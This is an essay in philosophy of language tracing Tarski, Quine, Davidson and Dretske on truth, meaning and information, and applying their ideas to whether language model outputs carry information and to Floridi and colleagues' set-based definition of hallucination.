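The first and last lines together are the instance of the T-schema for this sentence. We needed some botany to fill in the table, but the derivation used only the clauses. It doesn't refer to a proposition or to any possible world other than the actual one. It uses "not" and "and" to explain sentences that contain "not" and "and". Tarski replied to a complaint of this kind that a definition of "true" is circular only if the defining part contains "true" or words defined by means of it.

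### When someone may assert a sentence

One critic objected that Tarski's account commits logic to an uncritical realism, because it makes "Snow is white" true if snow is in fact white. In section 18 of the paper Tarski asks the critic to drop the words "in fact", because they give the impression that the definition is supposed to settle when we are entitled to assert a sentence. According to Tarski, the definition implies nothing about that, only that whoever asserts or rejects "Snow is white" must be ready to assert or reject "'Snow is white' is true" as well. He concludes that realists, idealists, empiricists and metaphysicians can all accept the definition and keep their views.

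An instance of the T-schema connects two sentences but doesn't show whether either is true. Suppose a model outputs "The Elm Street bridge closed on Tuesday." That sentence is true if and only if the Elm Street bridge closed on Tuesday. Someone who thinks the bridge closed and someone who thinks it stayed open all week can both accept this, because "if and only if" requires only that the two sides are both true or both false. To find out whether the bridge closed, they have to ask the highways department or go and look.

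Other critics complained that the definition supplies no general criterion for deciding which sentences are true. Tarski agreed, and he shared the common view that nobody will ever find one. He saw no defect in this, since many notions in logic, mathematics and theoretical physics also lack such a criterion. Even in mathematics, where proof is the standard way to find out whether a sentence is true, Tarski's definition implies that all but the most elementary theories have true sentences that are not provable, although every provable sentence is true.

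### Quine's case against propositions

Tarski set propositions aside as unclear, while Quine argued that we should give them up. Defenders of propositions had two main reasons for wanting them. First, sentences that mean the same are true or false together, so it seemed tidy to attach truth to the meaning they share. Second, a sentence's truth value can change, while a proposition's was supposed to be fixed. For example, "The Pope will visit Boston" was true before the Pope's last visit and false afterwards.

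Quine answers the problem of changing truth values by arguing that sentences can provide the same stability. We replace "I" and "here" with names and addresses, replace tenses with dates, and rephrase ambiguous words, until the truth value no longer depends on who is speaking or when. He calls the result an eternal sentence, whose truth value stays the same even if we don't know what it is.

Quine openly acknowledges how artificial this is. Few sentences in ordinary conversation are eternal, and he says that people actually deal with individual acts of uttering a sentence. Schwartz (2016), in *Quine and The Problem of Truth*, points out that Quine thought utterances were the primary things to be true or false, and used eternal sentences because they were convenient for theory, including logic.

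Quine argues against propositions themselves on the ground that we should not believe in a kind of thing unless we can say when we have one of them and when we have two. For propositions, this requires a general standard for when two sentences mean the same, and Quine thinks there is none. He adds that we can pick out a proposition only by giving a sentence that expresses it, so he finds it perverse to pass over the sentence, which we can see or hear, for something we can't.

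Quine's best-known argument is the indeterminacy of translation. He imagines a linguist translating a language with no known relatives, using only its speakers' behaviour. The linguist notices that people say "Gavagai" when a rabbit appears, tries the word out when another rabbit appears, and watches whether they agree. This works fairly well for remarks about what everyone can see. For the rest of the language, the linguist has to guess at words and grammar and keep whatever makes conversation go smoothly. Quine claims that two linguists could produce translation manuals that fit all the speakers' behaviour equally well, yet translate some sentences in ways that are not interchangeable in English. He thinks there would then be no fact about which manual was right, and so no fact about which proposition such a sentence expresses. The "Gavagai" example illustrates only a weaker claim, that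 behaviour doesn't determine whether the word refers to rabbits or to something present whenever a rabbit is. Both manuals could still translate the whole remark as "There's a rabbit".

Quine admits that he has no real case of two such manuals and relies on an artificial example from geometry. He also agrees with critics who say that the thesis depends on his behaviourism, the view that there is nothing to meaning beyond what observable behaviour in observable circumstances can reveal. Someone who thinks facts about speakers' brains help fix meaning therefore has much less reason to accept the thesis. Quine did not want to end the study of meaning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard van Orman Quine*, he said in 1981 that meaning was worth clarifying but a poor tool for clarifying anything else.

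A follower of Quine, who gives up propositions, still has to interpret a model's output. When a model answers "Paris", they must use the question to expand this to something like "Paris is the capital of France in 2026" before calling it true. The paraphrase can be wrong, although Quine asks less of it than a believer in propositions would, because it only has to determine a truth value and not capture a meaning.

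### Disquotation and semantic ascent

Quine introduced the word "disquotation" in *Philosophy of Logic* (1970). He says that when we call the sentence "Snow is white" true, we call snow white. The quotation marks shift the subject from snow to words, and "is true" shifts it back to snow. When we can quote the sentence, we don't need the word "true", because we can leave out both and say that snow is white.

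The words "is true" can't be removed from "Everything the report says is true". Suppose Anna says this about a dam report she hasn't read, because she trusts the engineers who wrote it. Without "is true", she would be left with "Everything the report says", which is not a sentence. She can't repeat the report's sentences instead, because she doesn't know what they are.

She can't say "For every *x*, if the report contains *x*, then *x*", because *x* takes the place of a name and the last *x* stands where a sentence should be. If we put in the name of a sentence, we get "If the report contains 'The spillway is cracked', then 'The spillway is cracked'", which asserts nothing. Adding "is true" after the last *x* solves the problem, because a name followed by "is true" is a sentence.

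Now suppose Ben opens the report. He can reason as follows:

1. Every sentence in the report is true.
2. "The spillway is cracked" is in the report.
3. So "The spillway is cracked" is true.
4. So the spillway is cracked.

The last step is disquotation. Anna's remark was about sentences she had never seen, but with Ben's help it leads to a conclusion about concrete.

Quine calls the move from talking about things to talking about sentences semantic ascent. Logicians need it constantly. They can generalize from "Socrates is mortal" to "All men are mortal" without mentioning sentences, because Socrates is one man among many. But to generalize from "If time flies then time flies", they have to say that all sentences of the form "If *p* then *p*" are true. Quine thinks physicists needed semantic ascent too. Einstein's theory of relativity changed the basic notions of distance and time, so it was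 hard to assess without relying on the old ones. Physicists could instead compare the two theories as systems of sentences and see that the new one organized the data more simply. Tarski had made a similar point about "The first sentence written by Plato is true", which we can't replace with Plato's sentence because nobody knows which sentence it was.

David (2008), in *Quine's Ladder*, examines the two and a half pages of *Philosophy of Logic* where Quine sets this out, and adds a step that Quine skipped. We start with sentences such as "Tom is mortal or Tom is not mortal" and "Snow is white or snow is not white". Using the T-schema, we move to "'Tom is mortal or Tom is not mortal' is true" and so on. The quoted sentences give us objects to generalize about, which we did not have before, so we can now say that every sentence of the form "*p* or not *p*" is true. David warns against reading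 this as a description of how people think, since nobody can run through infinitely many sentences, and anyone who could would not need the word "true".

### David's dilemma

David also sees a problem with the claim that "true" is dispensable whenever we apply it to a quoted sentence. Instances of the T-schema apply "true" to quoted sentences. If it is dispensable there, "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white" reduces to "Snow is white if and only if snow is white". This is a triviality about snow, so Quine can no longer use the instance to explain truth.

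Quine might answer that "true" is dispensable only when we assert that a sentence is true. Someone who asserts an instance of the schema does not assert that "Snow is white" is true, just as someone who says "You are a liar if and only if I am" does not accuse anyone of lying. But then Quine has no account of "true" in many other sentences, such as "If 'The spillway is cracked' is true, the town should evacuate", where the speaker does not assert that the quoted sentence is true or make a generalization.

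David repairs Quine's account in two ways. First, he drops the reference to assertion and says that whenever we apply "is true" to "Snow is white", even inside an "if" clause, we thereby apply "is white" to snow. Second, he weakens Quine's claim about when we could do without the word "true". On the weaker claim, if we did not need "true" for generalizations, we would not need it at all, because its use with quoted sentences serves only to explain the generalizations. The repair lets Quine keep the instances of the T-schema and, it seems to me, preserves what was right in his account. David suspects that Quine would not have liked it, since Quine distrusted counterfactual claims.

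### Disquotation with propositions

Quine presents disquotation just after arguing against propositions, but David shows that this kind of account does not depend on rejecting them. Someone who believes in propositions can replace the T-schema with "The proposition that *p* is true if and only if *p*". "The proposition that snow is white is true" then reduces to "Snow is white", and "Every proposition the report expresses is true" serves the same purpose as Anna's remark. David calls this "disthating" instead of disquotation, and the philosopher Paul Horwich holds a view of this kind. The usefulness of "true" is therefore no evidence against propositions, and Quine's case against them has to rest on his arguments about meaning.

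The T-schema still differs from the schema for propositions because its instances depend on how people use certain words. If English speakers had used "white" for the colour of grass, the sentence "Snow is white" would have been false even though snow was white. The proposition that snow is white would still have been true. Instances of the schema for propositions don't depend on word use in this way because the schema applies after the words have been interpreted.

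### Was Quine a deflationist?

Deflationists hold that the T-schema, or something close to it, covers everything there is to say about truth, and that searching for truth's underlying nature is a mistake. Many of them regard Quine as a founder. Tauriainen (2022), in *Quine's conflicts with truth deflationism*, lists many works that read him as a deflationist, including a 2012 book by Gary Kemp, and many others that do not. Kemp (2024), in *Quine's Tarskian Angle on Truth*, now argues firmly that Quine was not a deflationist.

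Kemp mainly argues that Quine, like Tarski, took the T-schema as a test for a definition and cared most about generalizations, for which the schema is not enough. In the small language, for example, we can use the schema to prove that "not (light is an input and not light is an input)" is true, and we can do the same for any other given sentence of this form. We can't prove in this way that every sentence of the form "not (*A* and not *A*)" is true, because a proof can use only finitely many instances of the schema. The satisfaction clauses let us prove this in a few steps. An object satisfies "not (*A* and not *A*)" unless it both satisfies *A* and does not satisfy *A*. No object can do that, whatever *A* is, so every sentence of this form is true.

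Kemp acknowledges that some recent work disputes how far this limitation goes. A deflationist could also accept the satisfaction clauses and still deny that truth has a hidden nature. But if deflationism means that the schema alone is enough, Kemp's argument seems decisive, since Quine set out the clauses himself and plainly thought he needed them.

Tauriainen reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. Quine wrote that no sentence is true unless reality makes it so, and Tauriainen takes this to commit Quine to something like the correspondence theory, on which a sentence is true because it matches part of the world. Kemp objects to the phrase "something like". Correspondence theorists believe in facts that true sentences match, and Quine did not. He argued that putting "it is a fact that" in front of the right side of a T-schema instance adds nothing. Quine still held that the truth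 of "Snow is white" depends on snow, but a deflationist can accept that too.

Schwartz thinks that both sides have overlooked how puzzling Quine found disquotation. The T-schema settles which sentences are true, since any two predicates that satisfy it must apply to the same sentences. Yet because of the liar paradox, no predicate in a sufficiently expressive language can satisfy it for every sentence of that language. On Schwartz's reading, this puzzle is what Quine meant by the problem of truth, and Quine did not share the deflationists' aim of showing that questions about the nature of truth are confused.

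Philosophers also dispute whether Quine should have tied truth to evidence. Lars Bergström argued in 1994 that Quine needed a second notion of truth, which he called empiricist truth. Roughly, a theoretical sentence is true in this sense if it follows from a theory that has no superfluous parts and implies all the true generalizations about what people can observe and no false ones. Quine replied that truth goes far beyond anything observation can check. Kemp sides with Quine, comparing the issue to a manual on picking fruit, which has to use the word "fruit" even though its advice is not part of what the word means.

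The way scientists talk about their mistakes supports Quine. When physicists gave up "Light rays are straight", they said that, to their surprise, light rays had not been straight after all, rather than that they had been straight until then. New evidence had changed what people were entitled to believe about light, but not the truth about it. Quine's short answer to how we can tell whether a sentence is true is that it depends on the sentence, and for "Snow is white" we look at snow. His longer answer is an account of scientific method, which he keeps separate from his account of truth.

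### Davidson: meaning from a theory of truth

Tarski took for granted that we understand the object language. His test requires the right side of each instance to be the named sentence itself or a translation of it, and he used this to define truth. Davidson (1967), in *Truth and Meaning*, instead took truth for granted and proposed to use a theory like Tarski's to give the meanings of sentences. "'Schnee ist weiß' is true if and only if snow is white" is useful to someone who knows no German, and a theory that yields such a statement for every German sentence would explain much of how to understand the language. Ludwig (2011), in *Donald Davidson*, calls Davidson's proposal one of the few genuinely new approaches to the theory of meaning in the second half of the twentieth century.

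Davidson wanted the theory to show how the meaning of a sentence depends on its words, as Montague did, but he thought that treating meanings as objects didn't help. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* lists both points as constraints on his theory. His example is "the father of Annette". To interpret this phrase, we need only the rule that "the father of", followed by a name, refers to the father of whoever the name refers to. The same rule lets us interpret "the father of the father of Annette". If we said instead that "the father of" stands for some special object, we would still have to explain how that object combines with Annette to yield a man. The clauses for the small language likewise determine a truth condition for each of its infinitely many sentences without assigning any of them a proposition.

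The best-known difficulty is that a theory can get every truth value right and still get meanings wrong. Lycan, in *Truth condition theories*, notes that a definition of this kind has trouble distinguishing expressions that apply to the same things but differ in meaning. In the small language, the inputs are light and water. Suppose we replace the clause for "is an input" with this one: an object satisfies "*x* is an input" if and only if it is light or water. The two sides of every instance we can derive still have the same truth value. But someone who learned the language from this theory would think that "Soil is an input" means that soil is light or water, and would know nothing about photosynthesis.

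Davidson discussed the extreme case, a theory that yields "'Snow is white' is true if and only if grass is green". In notes he added in 1982 he gave two replies. The first is that no reasonably simple theory could yield this and also get the conditions right for "That is snow" and "This is white", which people say while pointing at particular things. The second is that the instances must be laws about speakers, so they must hold even in cases that have not come up. This requirement rules out the clause about light and water, because if plants had not used water, speakers would not have called water an input. It does not obviously separate "2 + 2 = 4" from "There are infinitely many primes", since neither could have been false. Necessary truths therefore raise the same problem here as they do for sets of possible worlds, although the theory has no such sets. Some of Davidson's defenders reply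 that we should look at how the theory derives each instance, since the derivations for these two sentences use different clauses.

Davidson also had to explain how anyone could know that such a theory was correct for a particular group of speakers without already knowing what their sentences mean. His answer, radical interpretation, starts from a situation much like that of Quine's linguist. The interpreter observes which sentences people hold true and in what circumstances, and looks for a theory on which most of what they hold true is true and their beliefs largely fit together. Davidson called this assumption charity and thought it unavoidable. If speakers say "Es regnet" when it rains and not otherwise, the interpreter concludes that the sentence is true if and only if it is raining. An interpreter who knew that the speakers were usually wrong about the weather could not draw that conclusion.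 Someone can know what a particular sentence means without knowing whether it is true, but on Davidson's view nobody could work out what a whole language means without assuming that its speakers are right about many things.

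## Dretske: content as information carried from the world

Davidson's interpreter matches the sentences people hold true with the circumstances in which they hold them true, so the method requires people who already have beliefs. Fred Dretske (1932–2013), then at the University of Wisconsin, wanted to explain how a physical system could have beliefs at all. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), he looked for the answer in devices like gauges and doorbells, whose states depend on conditions elsewhere. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, describes information as something that existed in the world before minds did and is their raw material. On this view, content comes from a lawful connection between a signal and its source, and the connection exists whether or not anyone interprets the signal.

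### The definition, with a fuel gauge

A signal *r* carries the information that *s* is *F* if and only if

P(*s* is *F* | *r* and *k*) = 1, and P(*s* is *F* | *k*) < 1.

Here *k* is whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities at the source. Given *k* alone, it is uncertain whether *s* is *F*, and the signal removes that uncertainty completely.

Suppose a car has fuel on 70 of 100 mornings. The needle on its gauge never rises when the tank is empty, but it sticks at zero on two of the 70 mornings when there is fuel.

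| | Needle up | Needle at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel in the tank | 68 | 2 |
| Tank empty | 0 | 30 |

Before the driver looks, the probability that there is fuel is 0.7. If the needle is raised, that probability is 68/68 = 1, so the raised needle carries the information that there is fuel. If the needle is at zero, the probability that the tank is empty is 30/32, or about 0.94. This is less than 1, so that reading does not carry the information that the tank is empty.

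Suppose the gauge wears a little, and the needle also rises on three of the 30 empty mornings. The probability of fuel, given a raised needle, falls to 68/71, about 0.96. The raised needle no longer carries the information that there is fuel, even on the 68 mornings when there is some.

The information a signal carries depends partly on what the receiver already knows. In Dretske's chess example, a message that a knight is not on one square carries the information that it is on another, provided the receiver knows that the player's own pieces occupy every other square the knight could have reached. But a fuel gauge can't give a driver who filled the tank a minute ago the information that there is fuel, because for that driver the probability of there being fuel was already 1.

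The counts in the table stand in for probabilities that come from how the gauge works. A reading that matches a fact only by coincidence does not carry information about it. If two neighbours' rooms are both at 72°F, a thermometer in one of them carries information about that room only. It would not read 72 unless that room was at 72, but it would still read 72 if the other room cooled down.

The definition excludes mathematics. The probability that 2 + 2 = 4 is 1 regardless of what anyone knows, so no signal can carry the information that 2 + 2 = 4. A calculator's display may carry information about which keys someone pressed, but none about arithmetic. Dretske accepted this restriction, since he limited his account of knowledge to perceptual knowledge of things that could have been otherwise. It is a large restriction for anyone who wants to apply the definition to a model's mathematical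 output.

### Why information cannot be false

If the probability of fuel is 1 given the needle's position, there is fuel. Dretske therefore says that false information is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck. A statement's meaning can differ from the information it carries. When Herman says that he won't come to a party, his statement means only that he won't come, though it may also carry the information that he speaks English or that he dislikes the host. If he often declines invitations and then turns up, his statement still means that he won't come but does not carry that information.

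The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* makes the same distinction between natural and non-natural meaning. Colleen's spots naturally mean measles only if she has measles, while the sentence "Colleen currently has measles" has the same meaning whether or not she does.

Floridi and colleagues also reserve "information" for truthful content, but their definition can include a lucky guess, which Dretske's excludes because the guess would have been the same if the facts had been different.

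### The Xerox principle

According to Dretske's Xerox principle, if *C* carries the information that *B*, and *B* carries the information that *A*, then *C* carries the information that *A*. Sound waves reaching the kitchen carry the information that the doorbell is ringing. The ringing carries the information that someone is pressing the button, so the sound waves carry that information too.

The principle is one of Dretske's reasons for insisting on probability 1. If 0.9 were enough, each link in a chain could meet the threshold while the whole chain fell below it. For example, the probability that the bell is ringing, given the sound, might be 0.91, because a television sometimes makes the same noise. The probability that someone is pressing the button, given the ringing, might also be 0.91, because damp sometimes closes the circuit. If the two faults are independent, and the bell always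 rings when someone presses the button, the probability that someone is pressing it, given the sound, is 0.91 × 0.91, or about 0.83.

A lower threshold would also let a signal carry the information that something is square and the information that it is red without carrying the information that it is both. And it would break the link between information and knowledge, because someone who draws a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones does not know that it is red, even though the probability is 0.94.

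Dretske says that we work out the probabilities while holding certain conditions fixed, such as that no spring has broken and no one has tampered with the wires. He calls these channel conditions. This is his reply to the objection that nothing ever has probability 1, since such faults are always possible. If every logical possibility counted as noise, no signal would carry any information, just as no refrigerator would ever be empty if air molecules counted as contents. He admits that what we hold fixed is partly a pragmatic matter.

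*The Logic of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (2013) translates the definition into modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity. Roughly, a raised needle carries the information that there is fuel if there is fuel in every relevant possible world where the needle is up, and worlds with pranksters are usually not relevant.

### From information to belief

A belief can have false content, so its content cannot simply be the information it carries, which is always true. A signal also carries more information than the content of a single belief. Any signal that carries the information that a shape is square also carries the information that it is a rectangle and that it is not a circle, but believing that it is square is different from believing either of those things.

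Dretske (1981) distinguishes digital from analog form in *Sensation and Perception*, an extract from the book, to pick out a single content for a signal. A signal carries a piece of information about something in digital form if it carries no more specific information about that thing. The statement "The cup has coffee in it" carries in digital form the information that there is coffee in the cup. A photograph of the cup carries the same information in analog form, because it also shows roughly how much coffee there is and what colour the cup is.

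Dretske illustrates the conversion from one form to the other with a speedometer that can register 100 equally likely speeds, so each reading carries about 6.6 bits. The speedometer drives a device with four tones, the third of which sounds from 25 to 49 mph. That tone carries only 2 bits, because it narrows 100 possibilities to 25. The tone is the same at 32 mph and 43 mph, and by losing the difference between them, the device classifies both as speeds for third gear. For Dretske, recognising something always involves losing information in this way.

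Dretske uses learning to explain how a belief can be false. A teacher shows a child birds and other things, and corrects the child's mistakes, until some structure in the child's brain responds to the information that something is a bird. If the child sees an airplane after this learning period and says "bird", the airplane has triggered a structure that developed to carry the information that something is a bird, so the child has a false belief. Dretske compares this to a map, on which blue ink means water because map-makers use it to carry that information. A blue patch still means water even if the map-maker put it in the wrong place.

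### The disjunction problem

The philosopher Jerry Fodor, who thought some causal theory of content was probably right, argued in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style* (Fodor 1984) that this account of error fails. His argument is general, but the child's "bird" structure is a convenient example.

1. Birds trigger the structure, and so do some airplanes.
2. The structure therefore correlates better with "bird or airplane" than with "bird".
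3. If content depends on correlation, the structure means "bird or airplane".
4. The airplane is a bird or an airplane, so the child's belief is true.

The same reasoning makes any mistake count as a truth about a longer list of things. Dretske replies that only correlations from the learning period count, and no airplane appeared in the lessons. Fodor doubts that learning ever stops at a definite time, and he objects that the reply rules out false innate ideas. His main objection is that Dretske's correlations have to cover what would have happened as well as what did. If an airplane had flown past during a lesson, it would have triggered the structure, so the child was learning to respond to birds or airplanes all along.

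Replying that the teacher would have corrected the child makes the theory circular. The structure would then mean "bird" because the teacher intended it to, but the theory was supposed to explain intentions and other contentful states without presupposing any.

Dretske's reply to a related problem strengthens Fodor's objection to him. Everything that is water contains oxygen, so a child who learns to recognise water might seem to have learned to recognise oxygen. Dretske replies that we can test the child with rust or air, which contain oxygen but are not water, and see that the child does not respond. But the same kind of test with an airplane shows that the child does respond, as Fodor's objection requires.

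Fodor himself proposed a few years later that airplanes trigger the "bird" structure only because birds do, while birds would trigger it even if airplanes didn't. This is plausible for airplanes but less so for an electrode in the brain, which could presumably trigger the structure whether or not birds did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that no proposal for separating the causes that fix content from other causes has won general agreement.

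### The demand for probability 1

The philosopher Patrick Suppes, in *Probability and information* (1983), objected that Dretske's condition holds only in an idealised world. No Geiger counter in a serious experiment is perfectly efficient, so physicists expect some false alarms and misses, but it would be absurd to say that the experiment yielded no information. Dretske credits an attendant who reads a boiler's pressure gauge with knowing the pressure, but Suppes thinks the attendant knows at most what the gauge reads. He points out that scientists in the more precise fields have routinely reported the standard error of an observation since about the middle of the 19th century.

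Channel conditions don't fully answer this. They let us ignore a spring that might break but hasn't. The errors Suppes has in mind occur all the time in instruments that work properly, and nobody can trace them to a cause and remove it. Saying that the gauge carries the information that the pressure is within some range doesn't help either, because on the usual theory of errors any range leaves a small chance that the true value is outside it.

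Suppes was also untroubled by the failure of the Xerox principle at lower probabilities, because information decays as it passes from person to person and people allow for that. Isaac (2018) develops a graded alternative on which a signal's content is a list of logarithms of probability ratios. If each ratio compares the probability after the signal with the probability before it, a raised needle on the worn gauge scores about +0.45 for "fuel" and −2.83 for "empty", using logarithms to base 2. This account describes real instruments much better, but having this kind of content no longer guarantees truth, because the needle has the same scores on the three mornings when it rises over an empty tank.

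### Function

Dretske later dropped the learning period as a separate device and relied on function. Feser (2010) summarises the idea with a faulty doorbell. We take its ringing to mean that someone has pressed the button, even when nobody has, because the bell's function is to signal that. People gave the bell its function, so Dretske needed functions that don't depend on people, and he looked for them in biology. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line them up with the Earth's magnetic field, so that they swim away from surface water whose oxygen would kill them. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria can swim the wrong way, and their magnets seem to have misrepresented where the safe water is.

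In *Explaining Behavior* (1988) he applied this to beliefs. Ludwig's *Dretske on Explaining Behavior* (1993) sets out the steps. An internal state *C* first indicates that something is *F*, in the strict sense that requires probability 1. Learning then connects *C* to some movement because *C* indicates *F*, and this gives *C* the function of indicating *F*. If *C* later occurs without *F*, it misrepresents. As Stephen Stich puts Dretske's view, an indicator of *F* whose function is to indicate *F* is a representation of *F*.

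Most later theories in this family also combine information with history. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, say that a main reason for adding history is that informational relations alone leave no room for error. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, argues that Dretske's combination does not work, although the way it fails points towards a better theory.

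One difficulty is that functions can be as indefinite as correlations. The bacteria's magnets help them both by tracking the magnetic field and by leading them to safe water. If the magnets' function is only to track the field, the bar magnet causes no error. Fodor raised another difficulty. If a mechanism's function is to produce a belief only when it is true, every belief it produces while working normally must be true. Yet a careful person with good eyesight can be wrong because the evidence is misleading. Fodor thought this consequence might be easier to accept than it looks.

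Ludwig objects that *C* has its function only once it causes *M*, so the function can't explain why *C* causes *M*. He adds that believing someone has insulted you might lead to a retort, a blow or nothing, depending on what else you believe and want, so no single movement could give the belief its content. The first objection damages Dretske's explanation of behaviour more than his account of error, but the second affects both.

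### A report, a corpus and a model

Dretske allows that a printed page can contain information whether or not anyone knows how to extract it. Suppose a clerk at the highways department publishes a closure notice only after checking the department's log, and staff enter a bridge in the log only after putting up the barriers. If we treat the clerk's honesty and care as channel conditions, the probability that the Elm Street bridge closed on Tuesday, given a notice to that effect, is 1, so the notice carries the information that the bridge closed. Dretske similarly says that the fidelity of map-makers keeps information flowing to the people who use maps.

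A corpus, the body of text used to train a model, mixes such notices with other text. Suppose it contains 1,000 pages that each give the date of a bridge closure. Of these, 500 are official notices, all of them right, and 500 are forum posts, 30 of them wrong. Someone who can see that a page is an official notice still gets the information from it. For someone who sees only the sentence, the probability that the date is right is 0.97, so they do not get the information, even if the sentence came from an official notice. Removing the label from a page can therefore destroy information without changing a word of the sentence. If we hold fixed that people write the posts, each post does carry the information that someone wrote it, but that is information about the writer rather than the bridge.

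The Xerox principle seems to imply that a model's output carries information about bridges if it carries information about the notices and the notices carry information about bridges. The definition doesn't require the model to have seen a bridge or to understand the word, just as it doesn't require the wire between the button and the bell to understand visitors. People have what Floridi and colleagues call experience of the world and models don't, but on Dretske's account a chain can carry information as well as direct contact can.

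But every link in the chain has to meet Dretske's standard. If the model outputs the date from a randomly chosen page 98% of the time and a wrong date otherwise, the probability that the date is right is 0.97 × 0.98, or about 0.95. That is close to the odds for the bag of balls, so the output does not carry the information that the bridge closed on Tuesday, even if the bridge did close then. Appealing to channel conditions doesn't change this, because errors in the corpus and variation from random sampling are ordinary parts of how the model works, unlike the prankster at the gauge.

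An output doesn't carry the information just because it came from an official notice. Dretske describes a gullible man who will believe almost anything, including that there are three elephants in your backyard. If he sees the elephants, he knows they are there, but his telling you doesn't give you that information, because he might have said the same thing even if they weren't. Similarly, a model's "Tuesday" may come from the clerk's notice, but the model could just as easily have taken the word from a forum.

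A model can also be more reliable than its sources. If three pages each give the correct date for a bridge with probability 0.94, and their errors are independent, the probability that at least two are right is about 0.99. A model that outputs the majority date would be more reliable than any of the pages, which is the opposite of the decay Suppes expected. Pages often copy one another, so their errors are seldom independent. No number of fallible pages raises the probability to 1. But on a graded account like Isaac's, the model's output would still have a great deal of content about bridges.

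The strict standard is easiest to meet for an output like "Paris", since nearly every source agrees on the capital of France and one could reasonably treat the few exceptions as irrelevant. Even then, the output depends on how things were when people wrote the corpus, much as light from a distant star carries information about the star as it was when the light left. If France moved its government to Lyon tomorrow, an existing model would go on producing "Paris" until someone retrained it or gave it newer text.

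Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), argue that the internal states of language models carry information about the world. One of their examples is a small model that researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, with no description of the board. A separate program classified each square as black, white or empty from the model's internal activity alone, with an error rate of 1.7%. Goldstein and Levinstein mention that some theorists require only that a signal raise the probability of what it indicates, and this result easily meets that weaker condition.

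The Othello case may even meet Dretske's condition, since the errors could come from the separate program. But in Othello the moves and the rules determine the position exactly, so any state that preserves the list of moves carries the information about the board. Text about bridges, by contrast, does not determine where the barriers are.

An output that fails Dretske's test can still have a meaning, just as a patch of blue in the wrong place on a map still means water. If a model's words keep the roles that English speakers have given them, "The Elm Street bridge closed on Tuesday" means the same thing whether or not it carries information about the bridge. Disputes about grounding are about whether the words do keep those roles.

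## Floridi, Jia and Tohmé: applying the separation to language models

In December 2025 Floridi and colleagues put strings, propositions and possible worlds into one diagram and used it to compare a language model with a person looking something up. The diagram has two routes from a question to a set of propositions, one through texts that people have written and one through a model. Comparing the two sets gives a definition of hallucination exact enough to test on small examples.

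### Two routes from a question

Alice wants to know the primary inputs for photosynthesis. Floridi and colleagues call her state an epistemic situation, which includes her question, what she already knows and what she needs the answer for. On the human route, she consults texts and interprets them:

situation → texts → propositions

On the model route, she types a prompt, which software converts into tokens. A trained model with fixed weights turns the tokens into an output, and Alice interprets the output:

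situation → prompt → output → propositions

| Symbol | Contents | Kind of thing |
|---|---|---|
| *C* | texts that people have written | strings |
| *C′* | texts and prompts as tokens | strings |
| *O* | a model's outputs | strings |
| Pred(*W*) | all sets of possible worlds | propositions |
| *W* | possible worlds, including the actual one | worlds |

Each arrow is a relation, which may pair one starting point with several end points or with none, so an ambiguous text can lead to several propositions and one prompt to several outputs. Joining two relations pairs *a* with *c* whenever the first relation pairs *a* with some *b* and the second pairs that *b* with *c*. If Alice might type either of two prompts, and each could lead to three outputs, the joined relation pairs her situation with as many as six outputs. Sets and relations joined in this way form the category Rel. Floridi and colleagues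 consider the objection that a flow chart or ordinary set theory would have done as well, and reply that the formalism keeps loaded words such as "understanding" out of the comparison and extends easily to probabilities. Plain sets would also keep those words out, and they are enough for the tests below.

The diagram also has an arrow for experience, which runs directly from people to worlds and isn't used in the definition of hallucination. The model route has no such arrow, and Floridi and colleagues conclude that models get around the problem of grounding without solving it. Harnad (2025), in *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, agrees that models lack grounding but denies that they get around the problem, and calls what they do cheating.

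A person performs the last step on both routes, so Floridi and colleagues include misinterpretation among six points where the routes can diverge. The other five are tokenisation, biased training data, faulty generalisation in training, ambiguous prompts and random sampling. If Alice misreads a good output, the model route has failed. They are less consistent about whether an output has any content before she reads it. In one passage they describe outputs as mere data, but in another they define content as meaningful and identify it with the model's outputs.

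The interpretation arrow is flawed as drawn because it starts from the output alone. When a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris", Floridi and colleagues want the arrow to lead to the proposition that Paris is the capital of France. But "Paris" expresses other propositions in answer to other questions, so a relation defined on the string alone must pair it either with all of them or with the same one in every conversation. Starting the arrow from the prompt and output together solves the problem, and the examples below assume this change.

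### Why both routes end in propositions

Alice's textbook might list "sunlight, water and carbon dioxide" where the model's output is "CO₂ and light". These strings have little in common. We also couldn't compare the routes by the world each leads to, because a proposition usually holds in many worlds. "Light is an input" leaves everything else about the world open. Floridi and colleagues describe the mistake to avoid as a type error. Texts and outputs are strings, and worlds are what the strings are about, so to compare like with like we should compare propositions, which lie between the two.

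The comparison between the two routes doesn't involve the actual world, *w\**, so it can't establish whether anything is true. This is deliberate, as Floridi and colleagues describe their test as a check against a human benchmark rather than "absolute, external truth".

All mathematical truths are the same set of worlds, so a textbook that contains one theorem supports every true mathematical statement a model could output. None of those statements could therefore count as a hallucination.

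### The success condition

Let *B* be the set of propositions that a suitably idealised person in Alice's situation could draw from the texts, and *M* the set that she draws from the model's output. The model is sound in that situation if

*M* ⊆ *B*,

that is, if every proposition in *M* is also in *B*. A hallucination is a proposition that is in *M* but not in *B*.

For Alice's question, *B* contains three propositions: that light is an input, that CO₂ is an input, and that water is an input. If the output is "Light and CO₂", *M* contains the first two, so the model is sound. The answer is incomplete, so it would fail a condition that required *M* and *B* to be equal. If the output is "Light, CO₂, and Soil", the proposition about soil is a hallucination and the model is unsound, although the other two propositions are correct.

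The good result depends on Alice reading "Light and CO₂" as two propositions. If she reads it as one, that light and CO₂ are both inputs, then the only member of *M* is not in *B*, and a correct answer is classified as a hallucination. Floridi and colleagues divide the output into two propositions without comment.

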